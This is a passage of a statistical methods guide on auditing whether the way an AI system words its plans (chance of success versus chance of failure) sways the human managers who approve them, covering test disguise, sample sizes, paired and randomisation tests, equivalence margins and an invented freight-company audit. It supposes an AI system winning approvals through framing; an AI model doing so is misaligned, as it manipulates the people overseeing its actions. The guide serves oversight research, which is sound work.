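Averaged over the two wordings, notice lowers approval from 60% to 55%. It also halves the wording effect. The change in the effect is a difference in differences:

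(58 − 52) − (66 − 54) = −6 percentage points

Mummolo and Peterson used the same calculation to test whether knowing a hypothesis changed an experiment's result. Here the 95% interval for the change in the wording effect runs from about −25 to 13 points, so notice might eliminate the effect or double it. The auditor would need about four times as many verdicts to estimate this change as precisely as the average wording effect. The interval is even wider if the auditor randomly assigns notice once per manager and there are only a few managers.

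The wording of the notice determines which kind of awareness the auditor is measuring. "Some plans this month are tests" makes deciders aware of testing in general. A label on one plan makes them aware that this plan is a test, and a sentence about comparing descriptions reveals the test's purpose. An auditor who puts all three into one notice can't tell which of them changed the verdicts, so it is better to add them one at a time for different groups.

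A manager can't be made to forget a general notice about testing, so the auditor should decide at random, once for each manager, whether she receives it. A manager who has received the notice may tell a colleague who hasn't. Randomising by team or office reduces that problem but leaves fewer units to compare. Labels that mark single plans as tests are simpler because the auditor can randomise them separately for each plan, even with only one manager. But the first label reveals that tests exist, so the auditor is then comparing plans the manager knows are tests with plans she knows might be tests.

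If every manager has signed a consent form, nobody in the audit is completely unaware of being tested. The auditor can use old records to compare the managers' approval rates before and after they signed. A drop would suggest that general awareness made them stricter, but the plans may also have changed, as in the hand hygiene studies. Old records also can't show how the effect of wording changed unless the company was already choosing wordings at random.

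### Asking which plans seemed to be tests

When the auditor asks managers at the end of the audit what they suspected, she should start with a general question, such as "Did anything about this month's plans seem unusual?" She should then show each manager a mixed list of plans and ask which ones the manager took for tests at the time. Finally, she should ask what the manager thinks the audit was for. Asking about wording any earlier would reveal the purpose and influence the manager's other answers.

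The list has to include real plans, because otherwise a manager who suspects everything looks as though she has recognised every test. If the list contains 20 test plans and 40 real ones, and she says she suspected 8 of each, then she suspected 40% of the tests but also 20% of the real plans.

The auditor can estimate how many tests she really recognised by assuming that she suspects the others as often as she suspects real plans. If r is the share she recognises, h the share of tests she suspects and f the share of real plans she suspects, then

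h = r + (1 − r)f, so r = (h − f)/(1 − f)

This gives r = (0.40 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 25%. So the disguise failed for about 5 of the 20 test plans, and she suspected about 3 others for no good reason. But even unfounded suspicion can change how she reads a plan, so the auditor should use the full 40% to judge how much awareness affected her verdicts on the tests.

Guesses about the purpose need the same correction. In Mummolo and Peterson's surveys, someone choosing at random from six or seven hypotheses would have been right about 15% of the time. If guessers were equally likely to pick each option, about 20% of respondents had worked out the hypothesis, and the rest of the 33% who chose correctly had guessed. For paired designs, Lambdin and Shaffer asked an open question, which avoided lucky picks from a list but required them to decide which answers to count as correct.

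Managers' reports of whether they suspected a test can be wrong in either direction. After learning that some plans were tests, a manager may believe she knew all along. A manager who approved a reckless plan may instead hide her suspicions because she doesn't want to seem careless with a test. A button for reporting suspicions immediately would avoid relying on memory, but it would remind her of the audit every time she opened a plan.

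Dropping the plans that a manager recognised as tests would bias the comparison, because she decides whether a plan looks suspicious after reading its wording. Dropping the plans that she phoned an engineer about would bias it in the same way. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this problem by sorting people by whether they had guessed the purpose of a first experiment, then comparing the two groups' results in a second one. An auditor could sort managers by how many tests they recognised in the first month, then compare the groups' wording effects in the second month.

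### Correcting for recognised plans

Once the auditor has an estimate of how many test plans the managers recognised, a simple formula shows how far this could have distorted the result. Let s be the share of test plans that they recognise, and assume that it is the same in both wordings. Let a and b be the approval rates for wordings A and B when managers are unaware that the plan is a test, and a′ and b′ the rates when they are aware. The observed approval rates are

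- wording A: (1 − s)a + sa′
- wording B: (1 − s)b + sb′

Subtracting the second from the first gives

observed effect = (1 − s)(a − b) + s(a′ − b′)

If a share s of managers recognise the test, the observed effect of wording is (1 − s) times the effect on unaware managers plus s times the effect on aware managers. If wording has no effect on aware managers, the second term is zero, and the auditor can find the effect on unaware managers by dividing the observed effect by 1 − s.

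Suppose the observed effect is 12 points. If deciders recognised 6% of the plans, as they did in Houston, the unaware effect is 12/0.94, or about 12.8 points, only slightly more than the observed effect. If they recognised 50%, it is 12/0.50 = 24 points, twice the observed effect.

The assumption of no effect among recognised plans may be wrong, so the auditor should try others:

| Wording effect on recognised plans | Unaware effect if 6% recognised | Unaware effect if 50% recognised |
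| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 12.8 points | 24 points |
| 12 points | 12 points | 12 points |
| 24 points | 11.2 points | 0 points |

In the last row, managers exaggerate the effect on plans they know are tests, perhaps to please the auditor. If they recognise half the plans, that alone could produce the whole 12-point effect. If they recognise 6%, the effect on the plans they don't recognise stays between 11 and 13 points under all three assumptions. Disguising the tests well is therefore much more useful than correcting the results afterwards.

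Dividing by 1 − s also widens the confidence interval. The paired audit's interval of 2.7 to 21.3 points would become 2.9 to 22.7 with 6% recognised, and 5.4 to 42.6 with 50%. Both calculations assume that the auditor knows s exactly, which is optimistic when s comes from managers' memories.

Mummolo and Peterson made a similar calculation for their surveys. People who had guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment showed an effect about 6 points larger in the next one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They made up about 38% of the sample, so even if demand caused the whole difference, it would have added only 2 or 3 points to an effect of about 18. The researchers then subtracted 3 points from each of 40 effects in other survey experiments, and only two lost statistical significance. But if an audit is looking for a wording effect of 3 points, demand of this size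 could account for most or all of it.

The formula fails if managers recognise one wording more often than the other. Suppose wording itself has no effect on approval, and managers approve 60% of plans when unaware of the test but only 30% of those they recognise as tests. If they recognise 10% of the plans in wording A, they approve 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 30% = 57%. If they recognise 30% of the plans in wording B, they approve 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%. The auditor would find a 6-point gap only because managers recognised wording B more often, so it is important to report recognition rates separately for each wording.

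### Whether managers should always know

If managers read plans more carefully when they expect tests, the company could catch more bad plans by announcing that tests will continue indefinitely. American guidelines for workplace drug testing of federal employees offer a precedent. They require participating laboratories to run blind tests, so the laboratories know that some samples will be tests but not which ones.

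The benefit depends on whether the extra care lasts. In a study of outpatient clinics that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed, patients reported 13% better care when researchers began to watch, but quality returned to its earlier level within 10 to 15 consultations. In the second hand hygiene study, compliance rose by 8 points in each of two announced rounds, which suggests that staff went back to their old habits in between. A company might have to remind managers regularly and keep running real tests so that managers have reason to believe the reminders.

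Managers who spend longer on each plan because the queue is audited may also delay urgent fixes or pay less attention to other work. A company that adopts permanent audits for their deterrent effect should track how many flawed plans managers catch, how many sound plans they reject, and how long decisions take.

Even if managers review plans better when they know about an audit, the audit measures only how they review audited work. Suppose the wording effect is 4 points while managers know that tests are under way and 12 points at other times. If the company runs audits in one month out of four and the plans are spread evenly over the year, the average effect is (4 + 3 × 12)/4 = 10 points, but a report based on the audited months would give 4. If the company audits the queue all year and the managers stay alert, 4 is the right figure for that queue. It is still weak evidence about plans that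 managers approve elsewhere, such as emergency fixes at night, if they know that the auditor never puts tests there.

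## How many decisions an audit needs

An auditor who compares 10 decisions on wording A with 10 on wording B will usually learn very little, because chance can easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points between the approval rates. The number of decisions an audit needs depends mostly on how small an effect the auditor wants to detect and how often managers already approve plans.

### Power and the sample-size formula

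Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% two-sided test. They then have a 20% chance of missing the effect, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give this formula for the number of decisions in each group:

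n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pA − pB)²

pA and pB are the approval rates the auditor expects under the two wordings. The 1.960 comes from the 5% test and the 0.842 from the 80% power, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

The formula gives 258 decisions per wording for the approval rates in the earlier example, 66% and 54%. The manager in that example judged only 100 plans in each wording. An audit of that size has a power of about 41%, so it would miss a real 12-point effect more often than it would detect one.

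Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) point out in *Statistical primer* that halving the effect to be detected quadruples the required sample. Detecting a 6-point gap between approval rates of 63% and 57% would take about 1,040 decisions per wording.

The 80% convention comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect. An auditor may weigh the two differently, since a false alarm might lead a company to rewrite its plan descriptions unnecessarily, while a missed effect leaves the AI system able to win approvals through its wording. For 90% power, the auditor replaces 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the requirement from 258 decisions to 345.

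Choosing the effect size to plan for is harder than applying the formula. Both guides recommend the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn that this difference may be larger than the true effect, which would make the study too small to detect it. They also distrust estimates from small pilot studies, because pilots that look interesting enough to follow up tend to overestimate the effect. For an audit, the smallest effect that matters is still a sensible target, since missing a smaller one is acceptable. But the auditor then can't treat a non-significant result as proof that wording has no effect.

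An audit just large enough to detect an effect will measure it imprecisely. With 258 decisions per wording, the 95% interval around a 12-point gap runs from about 4 to 20 points. The auditor would need about 1,135 decisions per wording to narrow the interval to 4 points either side.

If the auditor can't collect enough decisions, Hickey and colleagues suggest calculating the smallest effect the available sample could reliably detect. With 100 decisions per wording and approval near 60%, an audit has 80% power only for effects of about 19 percentage points or more. The auditor can then decide whether such an audit is worth running or should be combined with audits at other companies.

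### How the approval rate changes the answer

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of plans. An audit of prompts would need about seven times as many decisions as an audit of plans to detect a wording effect of the same relative strength.

Relative strength here means the odds ratio. The odds of approval are the number of approvals for each rejection, so 61% approval gives odds of 61/39, or 1.56. If wording B divides those odds by 1.5, they fall to 1.04 and approval drops to 51%. If approval starts at 97%, the same odds ratio lowers it only to 95.6%. The formula gives roughly 390 decisions per wording at 61% approval and roughly 2,700 at 97%.

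Most verdicts in the larger audit add little information, because the comparison depends on the difference between two small rejection counts. Among 2,700 decisions in each wording, the auditor would expect about 80 rejections under wording A and 120 under wording B. A manager who reviews 200 plans every three months could provide 780 decisions in about a year, but 5,400 would take her almost seven years.

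High approval doesn't always make an audit harder. If the auditor looks for a fixed drop in percentage points, the requirement falls as approval rises:

| Approval in wording A | Decisions per wording, odds ratio of 1.5 | Decisions per wording, drop of 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 61% | 390 | 380 |
| 80% | 530 | 290 |
| 90% | 910 | 200 |
| 97% | 2,700 | 110 |

The 10-point drop in the last column is optimistic for the permission prompts, because a drop that size from 97% would more than quadruple the rejections. If people approve almost everything, few of their decisions are close enough for wording to change. The odds ratio is therefore probably better for predicting the effect an auditor will find, though percentage points are better for judging whether that effect matters. Naqvi and colleagues list planning around a relative difference as a common mistake, and a company that wouldn't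 care about a drop from 97% to 95.6% has no reason to collect 5,400 decisions to detect it.

An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing plans that managers often reject. The result then applies to close decisions and will overstate how much wording matters across the whole queue.

An AI system can also take far more actions than people decide on. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval prompts. The auditor should count only the requests that a person saw. People who still read the prompts may be more careful than those who turned them off.

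### How many pairs must differ

When a manager judges each plan in both wordings, a two-sided exact McNemar test can give a p-value below 0.05 only if her verdicts differ on at least six plans, however many she judges. The smallest possible p-value for k such plans is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which occurs when she approves the same wording every time. This is 0.0625 for five plans and about 0.031 for six.

With more differing pairs, the split can be less one-sided:

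| Differing pairs | Most even split with p below 0.05 | Plans needed on average if 24% of verdicts differ | Plans needed on average if 6% differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 25 | 100 |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 50 | 200 |
| 24 | 18 to 6 | 100 | 400 |

The 6% column describes the best case for a queue with 97% approval in either wording.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact test is too cautious. Across 9,595 scenarios in which the two conditions were equally good, its false-alarm rate averaged 2%, compared with a nominal 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the two-sided p-value. With five pairs that all favour A, this lowers the p-value from 0.0625 to 0.031, so five pairs are enough for significance at the 5% level. For the split of 18 to 6, it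 falls from 0.023 to 0.015. The mid-p test never exceeded the 5% rate in their scenarios, but it is not guaranteed to stay within it elsewhere. The auditor should choose one version before seeing the verdicts.

Pairs usually require far fewer verdicts. If r is the reversal rate and d the average wording effect, both written as proportions, the approximate number of plans for 80% power is

n = 7.85 × (r − d²) / d²

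With a reversal rate (r) of 24% and an effect (d) of 12 points, this gives about 123 plans, or 246 verdicts. Separate groups would need 516 verdicts. If the manager repeats a fifth of her first verdicts from memory, r and d both shrink by a fifth and the requirement rises to about 156 plans, or 312 verdicts, which is still far fewer than separate groups would need.

Survey research shows a similar gain. Jordan and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 1,000 respondents if each answers once, but only 200 to 600 if each answers twice, depending on how closely the two answers agree. According to List, designs with separate groups sometimes need four to eight times as many people as paired designs, and pairing helps most when the effect is small.

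### Eight plans and 70 possible assignments

A manager who oversees only major changes may see just eight suitable plans in a year. The usual formulas rely on approximations that fail with so few plans, but the auditor can use a randomisation test, which relies only on how the wordings were randomly assigned.

Suppose the auditor shows four of the eight plans, picked at random, in wording A and the other four in wording B. There are C(8,4) = 70 ways to do this. If wording makes no difference, the manager would have given each plan the same verdict under any of those assignments. The auditor can therefore keep the eight verdicts fixed, calculate the gap in approval for all 70 assignments and count how many produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

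If she approved all four plans in wording A and rejected all four in wording B, only the real assignment and its mirror image give so large a gap. The two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, which is the smallest that eight plans can produce. A single exception is enough to lose significance:

| Approved in A | Approved in B | Assignments with at least as large a gap | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
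| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 70 | 0.03 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 10 of 70 | 0.14 |
| 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 30 of 70 | 0.43 |
| 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 70 of 70 | 1.00 |

Such an audit has very low power. Even if the manager approved 90% of plans in wording A and 10% in wording B, she would approve every plan in A and reject every plan in B only about 43% of the time. With approval rates of 66% and 54%, this would happen about 1% of the time. If she approved 97% of plans overall, she would most likely approve all eight, leaving no difference between the wordings to test.

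With six plans, as with six weeks in a switchback audit, the smallest p-value is 0.10, so the audit can't reach significance at the 5% level. With ten plans there are 252 possible assignments, and the result can still be significant if one decision breaks the pattern. The test must also count only the assignments that could have happened. If the auditor filled the list in two sets of four, each with two As and two Bs, only 6 × 6 = 36 assignments were possible and the smallest p-value is 2/36, or 0.056. Such sets are useful in a large audit, but with only eight plans they make significance at the 5% level impossible.

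The randomisation test requires few assumptions. The plans don't have to resemble one another or represent any larger group. But a small p-value shows only that the wording changed at least one verdict among these eight plans.

### Graded answers and better blocks

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. The auditor can also ask managers to rate their confidence in each plan from 0 to 100, or count the changes they request. These measures can reveal an effect of wording even when no verdict changes, so a manager who approves every plan still supplies some information.

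Using confidence scores instead of verdicts could reduce the sample most when approval is high. Suppose managers' confidence follows a bell curve, they approve any plan above a fixed level and they report their confidence accurately. Naqvi and colleagues give the sample size for comparing two averages as 2 × 7.85/d², where d is the gap between the averages in standard deviations. At 61% approval, an auditor testing for a wording effect with an odds ratio of 1.5 would then need about 245 scores per wording instead of 390 verdicts. At 97% approval, the auditor would need about 490 instead of 2,700. Real scores are noisier, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

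Approval should still be the main outcome, even if a graded outcome such as a confidence score gives a clearer result. If wording B lowers managers' confidence from 90 to 85 but they still approve every plan, avoiding that wording wouldn't get the AI system any more approvals. Asking for a score may also make a manager think harder about a plan she would otherwise have approved at a glance.

Blocking can narrow the interval without adding plans. In the earlier example, blocking by risk narrowed it as much as raising the sample from 100 to 145 plans per wording would have. Blocking helps only if the blocks predict the verdicts. Grouping plans by the day of the week would probably not help, but grouping them by a colleague's guess about whether the manager will approve each one, recorded before the random draw, might help a lot.

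Restricting the audit to similar plans, such as database updates, also reduces the noise, but the result provides little evidence about other kinds of plans.

### Pooling managers and plans

If no manager sees enough plans for a separate audit, the auditor can combine verdicts from several managers. But verdicts from the same manager tend to be similar, so they can provide less information than the same number of independent verdicts.

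For an audit that draws one wording per manager, Naqvi and colleagues give the correction as a design effect, by which the auditor multiplies the required sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of verdicts per manager, and the ICC, or intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between managers. With 20 verdicts per manager and an ICC of only 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. The audit then needs about 760 decisions per wording instead of 390, or 38 managers per wording. The auditor can avoid most of this increase by randomizing the wording for each plan rather than for each manager.

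Plans vary too, and researchers often forget to allow for that. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes psychologists who test many people on a few words or faces, then analyse the results as though only the people were a sample. The psychologists' conclusions may not hold for other words or faces. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) demonstrates substantial bias in such analyses.

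It is easy to make the same mistake in an audit. Suppose 50 managers judge the same eight plans, four in wording A and four in wording B. That gives 400 verdicts, but if the four plans in wording A happen to be better, every manager will tend to approve them. The results will seem to show a convincing effect of wording when the difference comes entirely from the choice of plans. Mirrored versions remove that error, but these eight plans may still be unusually sensitive to wording.

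A multilevel model, which Judd and colleagues call a mixed model, estimates these sources of variation together. For manager i and plan j, it can take the form

log odds of approval = (b₀ + mᵢ + pⱼ) + (b₁ + uᵢ + vⱼ) × w

where w is +½ for wording A and −½ for wording B. The term b₀ sets the general level of approval, mᵢ describes how lenient the manager is, and pⱼ how attractive the plan is. The term b₁ is the average effect of wording, uᵢ is how much more or less than average it affects this manager, and vⱼ does the same for this plan. If b₁ is 0.405, the odds ratio for a typical manager and plan is 1.5.

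The model treats the managers and plans as samples from larger groups, so its interval for b₁ allows for managers and plans that the auditor didn't test. It can also estimate each manager's sensitivity by combining her verdicts with the group's. If she has judged only a few plans, her estimate will stay close to the group average, and the auditor will learn little about her own sensitivity.

Judd and colleagues show that adding people can't make up for having too few items, which here are the plans. Suppose the average wording effect is 12 points, but it varies between plans with a standard deviation of 15 points. With eight plans, the standard error can't fall below 15/√8 = 5.3 points, however many managers judge them. The 95% interval would extend at least 12.5 points either side of the estimate, and the audit would detect the effect only about half the time. With 32 plans, the interval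 could be as narrow as about 5.4 points either side.

Enlarging whichever sample is smaller is therefore usually best. In Judd and colleagues' example, adding 10 people to a study with 300 people and 10 items will generally help much less than adding 10 items. Giving each person different items also helps. If 30 people all judge the same 15 items, the study covers only those 15, but if each person judges a separate set of 15, it covers 450. A compromise is to split the people into three groups of 10 and give each group its own 15 items, which covers 45.

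A live queue already works like the version with 450, because each plan normally goes to one manager. The drawback is that someone has to write and check two descriptions of every plan. An auditor who can prepare only a few pairs, or who has only two or three managers, can still report the effect for those plans or managers, but not as an estimate for the company's plans or managers in general.

### Checking the results as they arrive

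Ordinary significance tests produce extra false alarms if an auditor with a slow queue checks the verdicts each month and stops once the answer looks clear. If wording has no effect and the auditor runs a 5% test on all the verdicts so far after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. An auditor who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get a significant result even when wording has no effect.

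An auditor who fixes the number of looks in advance can keep the overall risk of a false positive near 5% by using a stricter threshold at each look. For five equally spaced looks, that threshold is p below about 0.016.

Other tests remain valid however often the auditor looks. One of them works like a series of bets, and it suits paired verdicts because each differing pair is a fair coin toss if wording doesn't matter. The auditor starts with 1 point, puts half on wording A and half on wording B, and updates the two halves whenever a plan's verdicts differ:

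- if the pair favours A, the A half grows by 50% and the B half shrinks by 50%;
- if the pair favours B, the reverse happens.

If the wording has no effect, the bets neither gain nor lose on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 points is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as the total reaches 20 and report an effect at the 5% level.

This freedom makes the test slower to reach a result. After 18 pairs favouring A and 6 favouring B, the total is 0.5 × 1.5¹⁸ × 0.5⁶, or about 11.5 points, which is short of the 20 needed. The exact McNemar test on the same pairs gave a p-value of 0.023. If pairs kept arriving in roughly the same proportion, the total would pass 20 at about the 29th pair, after about 120 plans instead of 100. Even if every pair favoured A, the auditor would need ten pairs instead of six.

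An auditor who collects evidence over a long period also has to assume that they are still measuring the same thing. If the company replaces its AI system in the second year, the new system may write differently and propose different plans. The running total would then combine two effects, and a strong effect in the first year could hide the fact that the new system's wording has no effect.

### Stand-in panels

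When real managers are scarce, the auditor can hire other people to judge the plans. Anthropic obtained 1,053 verdicts on dangerous commands this way, more than any one company's managers could have supplied in a reasonable time. That panel would still have been too small for some wording tests. With 13.6% of testers refusing, detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 between two descriptions of the command would require about 1,400 testers.

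An audit that uses a panel of hired testers measures how the panel responds to wording, and the company's own managers may respond differently. The testers don't know the company's systems and won't have to repair them if a plan fails, which could make them either more or less sensitive to wording than the managers. People who knew a lot about basketball responded less to the wording of a player's record, which suggests that experienced managers would respond less than a panel. But the physicians in McNeil's study of cancer treatments responded as much as the patients did. Jordan and colleagues recommend asking each person twice, in both randomly recruited and opt-in panels, though all of their participants were American adults answering questions about public policy.

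Panels are more useful for preparation. The auditor can test twenty pairs of descriptions on a panel, then show the real managers the three pairs with the largest gaps in approval. The panel results will overstate the effects for those three pairs because the auditor chose them for their large gaps, so the estimate has to come from the managers' verdicts. If the managers' results resemble the panel's on several pairs, the auditor has some reason to trust the panel on similar plans.

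### Why a significant result from a small audit is usually too large

In the audit with 100 plans per wording, the standard error was about 6.9 points, so only a gap of 13.5 points or more could be significant. If the true effect is 5 points, any significant gap must be at least 2.7 times the true effect.

Gelman and Carlin propose calculating how bad this problem is for a given design. The auditor assumes a true effect, imagines repeating the audit many times and looks only at the repetitions that reach significance. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M error, is the average size of those estimates divided by the true effect. The Type S error rate is the share of them that point in the wrong direction. For an audit with a standard error of 6.9 points, the results are:

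| True effect | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 6% | 16 points | 8.1 | 20% |
| 5 points | 11% | 17 points | 3.4 | 3% |
| 12 points | 41% | 19 points | 1.5 | Less than 0.1% |
| 20 points | 83% | 22 points | 1.1 | Almost none |

Gelman and Carlin find that exaggerated effect estimates become a problem when statistical power falls below about 50%, and estimates in the wrong direction become a problem when it falls below about 10%. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12.

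Even a large sample may not give a study enough power if the effect is tiny. For example, a study of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter. Earlier research on the sex ratio suggested that any real difference was well below 1 point. Even if the real difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from that study would overstate it about eightfold on average and would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

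The assumed effect has to come from outside the audit. If the auditor found a gap of 19 points and used 19 as the true effect, the reasoning would be circular, and the audit would seem to have had high power and little exaggeration. The auditor could instead use results from similar audits of wording. Naqvi and colleagues advise treating published effects as upper bounds, because studies that find large effects are more likely to be published, and suggest planning around the lower end of a published confidence interval.

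Some statisticians doubt that these calculations are useful. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, calls the idea of Type S errors conceptually incoherent and says better tools exist for teaching people about inflated effects. One is to state the smallest estimate that could have been significant (13.5 points here), which requires no guess about the true effect. In a reply published with the post, Gelman says he still recommends the calculations, although he rarely needs them in his own work because he seldom selects results by their significance.

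The disagreement matters little for an audit, because both sides accept that selecting significant results inflates the estimated effects. An auditor can always report the 13.5-point threshold and add the table if there is a reasonable outside estimate. A company that runs many small audits should also publish all of them, because the combined estimate is right on average only if it includes the audits without significant results.

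### A single decision that nobody can repeat

Suppose a manager reads wording A of a plan to merge two companies' customer databases and approves it. Because the merger will happen only once, no audit can establish whether she would have rejected the plan if she had read wording B.

A single decision can't show whether the wording mattered, because the verdict the manager would have given under the other wording is missing, not because the sample is small. List explains that an experimenter can observe at most one of the outcomes a person could have produced at a given moment. Showing the manager wording B afterwards reveals what she thinks after reading wording A, approving the plan and perhaps discussing it with colleagues. Showing wording B to another manager reveals only that manager's view. Asking her whether the wording influenced her doesn't help much, since people usually don't know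 how another description would have affected them. A randomisation test can't help, because with one plan there are only two possible assignments and the p-value is always 1.

The auditor can at most describe similar decisions. If managers approve 66% of comparable plans in wording A and 54% in wording B, then between 12 and 46 of every 66 plans approved in wording A (18% to 70%) would have been rejected in wording B. In the paired audit, the figure was 18 of 66, or 27%. But the merger may differ from all of these plans in ways that matter, and the company cannot tell from these percentages whether it would have been rejected in wording B.

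## A complete audit worked through with numbers

The freight company, plans and results in this example are invented. An AI system drafts plans to change the company's booking software, and six managers approve or reject them. The managers handle about 1,000 plans a year, of which 300 are eligible for the audit because they can wait while someone writes a second description. Each eligible plan goes to one manager, who judges it once.

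The company wants to know whether the AI system gets more plans approved by stating a plan's chance of success instead of its chance of failure, and how often a manager's verdict on a plan depends on that choice. The auditor therefore assigns each real plan one of the two wordings at random, and repeats some plans later in the year without telling managers that they are repeats.

Psychologists sometimes combine designs in a similar way. In *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, the researchers first analysed only each person's first choice, which no earlier choice could have influenced, and then all the choices. On first choices, people gambled more often when the text described losses (60%) than gains (38%). The whole effect came from problems with a high probability of gain (79% versus 29%). With a low probability, there was no significant difference. An audit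 that mixes safe and risky plans could hide a similar contrast, so it helps to record each plan's chance of success.

### The protocol

The auditor writes the protocol before the first plan enters the audit and leaves a dated copy with someone outside the company. It states:

- **Wordings.** A gives the chance of success, as the AI system normally does, and B gives the chance of failure. The rest of the text is identical.
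- **Assignment.** A program draws one wording for each plan, 150 of each. Every manager gets 50 plans, 25 in each wording.
- **Main outcome.** This is the approval rate in wording A minus the approval rate in wording B. Approval with conditions counts as approval, and a plan still undecided after 14 days counts as not approved.
- **Equivalence margin.** The margin is 10 percentage points in either direction.
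- **Hidden repeats.** Forty plans, picked at random, return to the same manager in disguise at least eight weeks later. Twenty return in the other wording and 20 in the original one, and in each group half the plans first appeared in A.
- **Exclusions.** The auditor drops a plan only if its two descriptions state different facts. A reader who hasn't seen the verdicts decides this.
- **Stopping rule.** The audit ends after the 300th plan, and nobody compares the approval rates before then.
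- **Analysis.** The auditor calculates a 95% interval for the main outcome and compares the two kinds of repeat with Fisher's exact test.

The repeats make up about 4% of everything the managers review, which is below the 5% target at the Houston laboratory.

Evidence from psychology suggests how much fixing a plan in advance can matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) cites a comparison of ordinary psychology articles with Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Part of this large gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas.

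The exclusion rule is deliberately not based on how long a manager spent on a plan. Chandramouli and Gernand removed 14 of 212 survey participants for finishing in less than a third of the median time, under a rule they wrote before examining the data. Such a rule could bias an audit. If wording A reassures managers and they approve plans worded that way faster, dropping fast verdicts would remove more approvals from A than from B.

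The stopping rule prevents false positives from repeated checking. Patra and Jha simulated studies of an effect that didn't exist. Checking the results 100 times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced a false positive in 37.6% of them. For a company that wants to stop early, *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) describes a test that allows repeated checking and takes a margin into account.

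### Choosing the margin

If the true effect were as large as the 10-point margin, the company's AI system would get 30 more approvals a year by always using wording A than by always using wording B. The company's director decides that she would change the descriptions for a difference that large, but not for a smaller one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend asking questions of this kind, such as how large a result must be to change practice. They accept that people will answer differently and ask researchers to justify their choice openly.

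The 10-point figure comes from Chandramouli and Gernand's work on language models, where they call it a judgement. The choice affected their conclusions, since none of the 24 intervals they calculated lay wholly within 5 points of zero, while two lay within 10 and six within 15.

When nobody can say what size of effect matters, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests setting the margin at the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably test. This is a poor way to set the margin for a safeguard. With 150 plans in each wording, the margin would be about 18 percentage points, so the company could call an effect on 54 plans a year negligible just because its audit was small.

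### How an equivalence test works

To show that the effect of wording is negligible, the auditor needs an equivalence test, because a non-significant difference doesn't prove that wording has no effect. The test starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the margin, and checks whether the data rule that out.

The usual method uses two one-sided tests. Suppose a larger audit has 300 plans in each wording, and managers approve 180 in wording A (60%) and 171 in wording B (57%). The difference is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.0 points.

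- If the true effect were +10 points, a difference as low as 3 would be 1.74 standard errors below it, which gives a p-value of 0.04.
- If the true effect were −10 points, a difference as high as 3 would be 3.2 standard errors above it, which gives a p-value below 0.001.

Both p-values are below 0.05, so the auditor can conclude that the effect is smaller than 10 points in either direction. The auditor can reach the same answer more quickly by checking that the 90% interval, which runs from −3.6 to 9.6, lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.

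Some sources, including Chandramouli and Gernand and the engineering guide *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), require the 95% interval to fit within the margin instead. Here the 95% interval runs from −4.9 to 10.9, so the result would fail. The freight company uses this stricter test because wrongly declaring that wording doesn't affect its approvals would be worse than running the audit for longer.

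### The three verdicts

| Verdict | Rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | The difference is at least 10 points in either direction and the 95% interval excludes zero | 15 points, interval 8 to 22 |
| Within the margin | The whole 95% interval lies between −10 and 10 points | 4 points, interval 1 to 7 |
| Undetermined | Anything else | 8 points, interval 2 to 14 |

In the second row, wording almost certainly has some effect, but one too small for the company to act on. Campbell and Gustafson (2017), in *Conditional Equivalence Testing*, would call this result positive, because their procedure counts any interval that excludes zero as positive and tests for equivalence only when the interval includes zero. They acknowledge that a positive result like this one looks much more like a negative one. The company's rule is more useful for an audit, because the company has already decided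 that 4 points don't matter.

In the third row wording also has an effect, but the audit can't tell whether the effect is larger or smaller than 10 points.

The company's own audit is too small to show that the effect of wording is "within the margin". Even if managers approved exactly 90 of 150 plans in each wording, the interval would run from −11 to 11 percentage points. The company would need about 500 plans in each wording, or more than three years of plans, to have an 80% chance of reaching that verdict when wording has no effect. It goes ahead because one year of plans is enough to detect a large effect, and it states in the protocol that a small difference will leave the question open.

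### The main result

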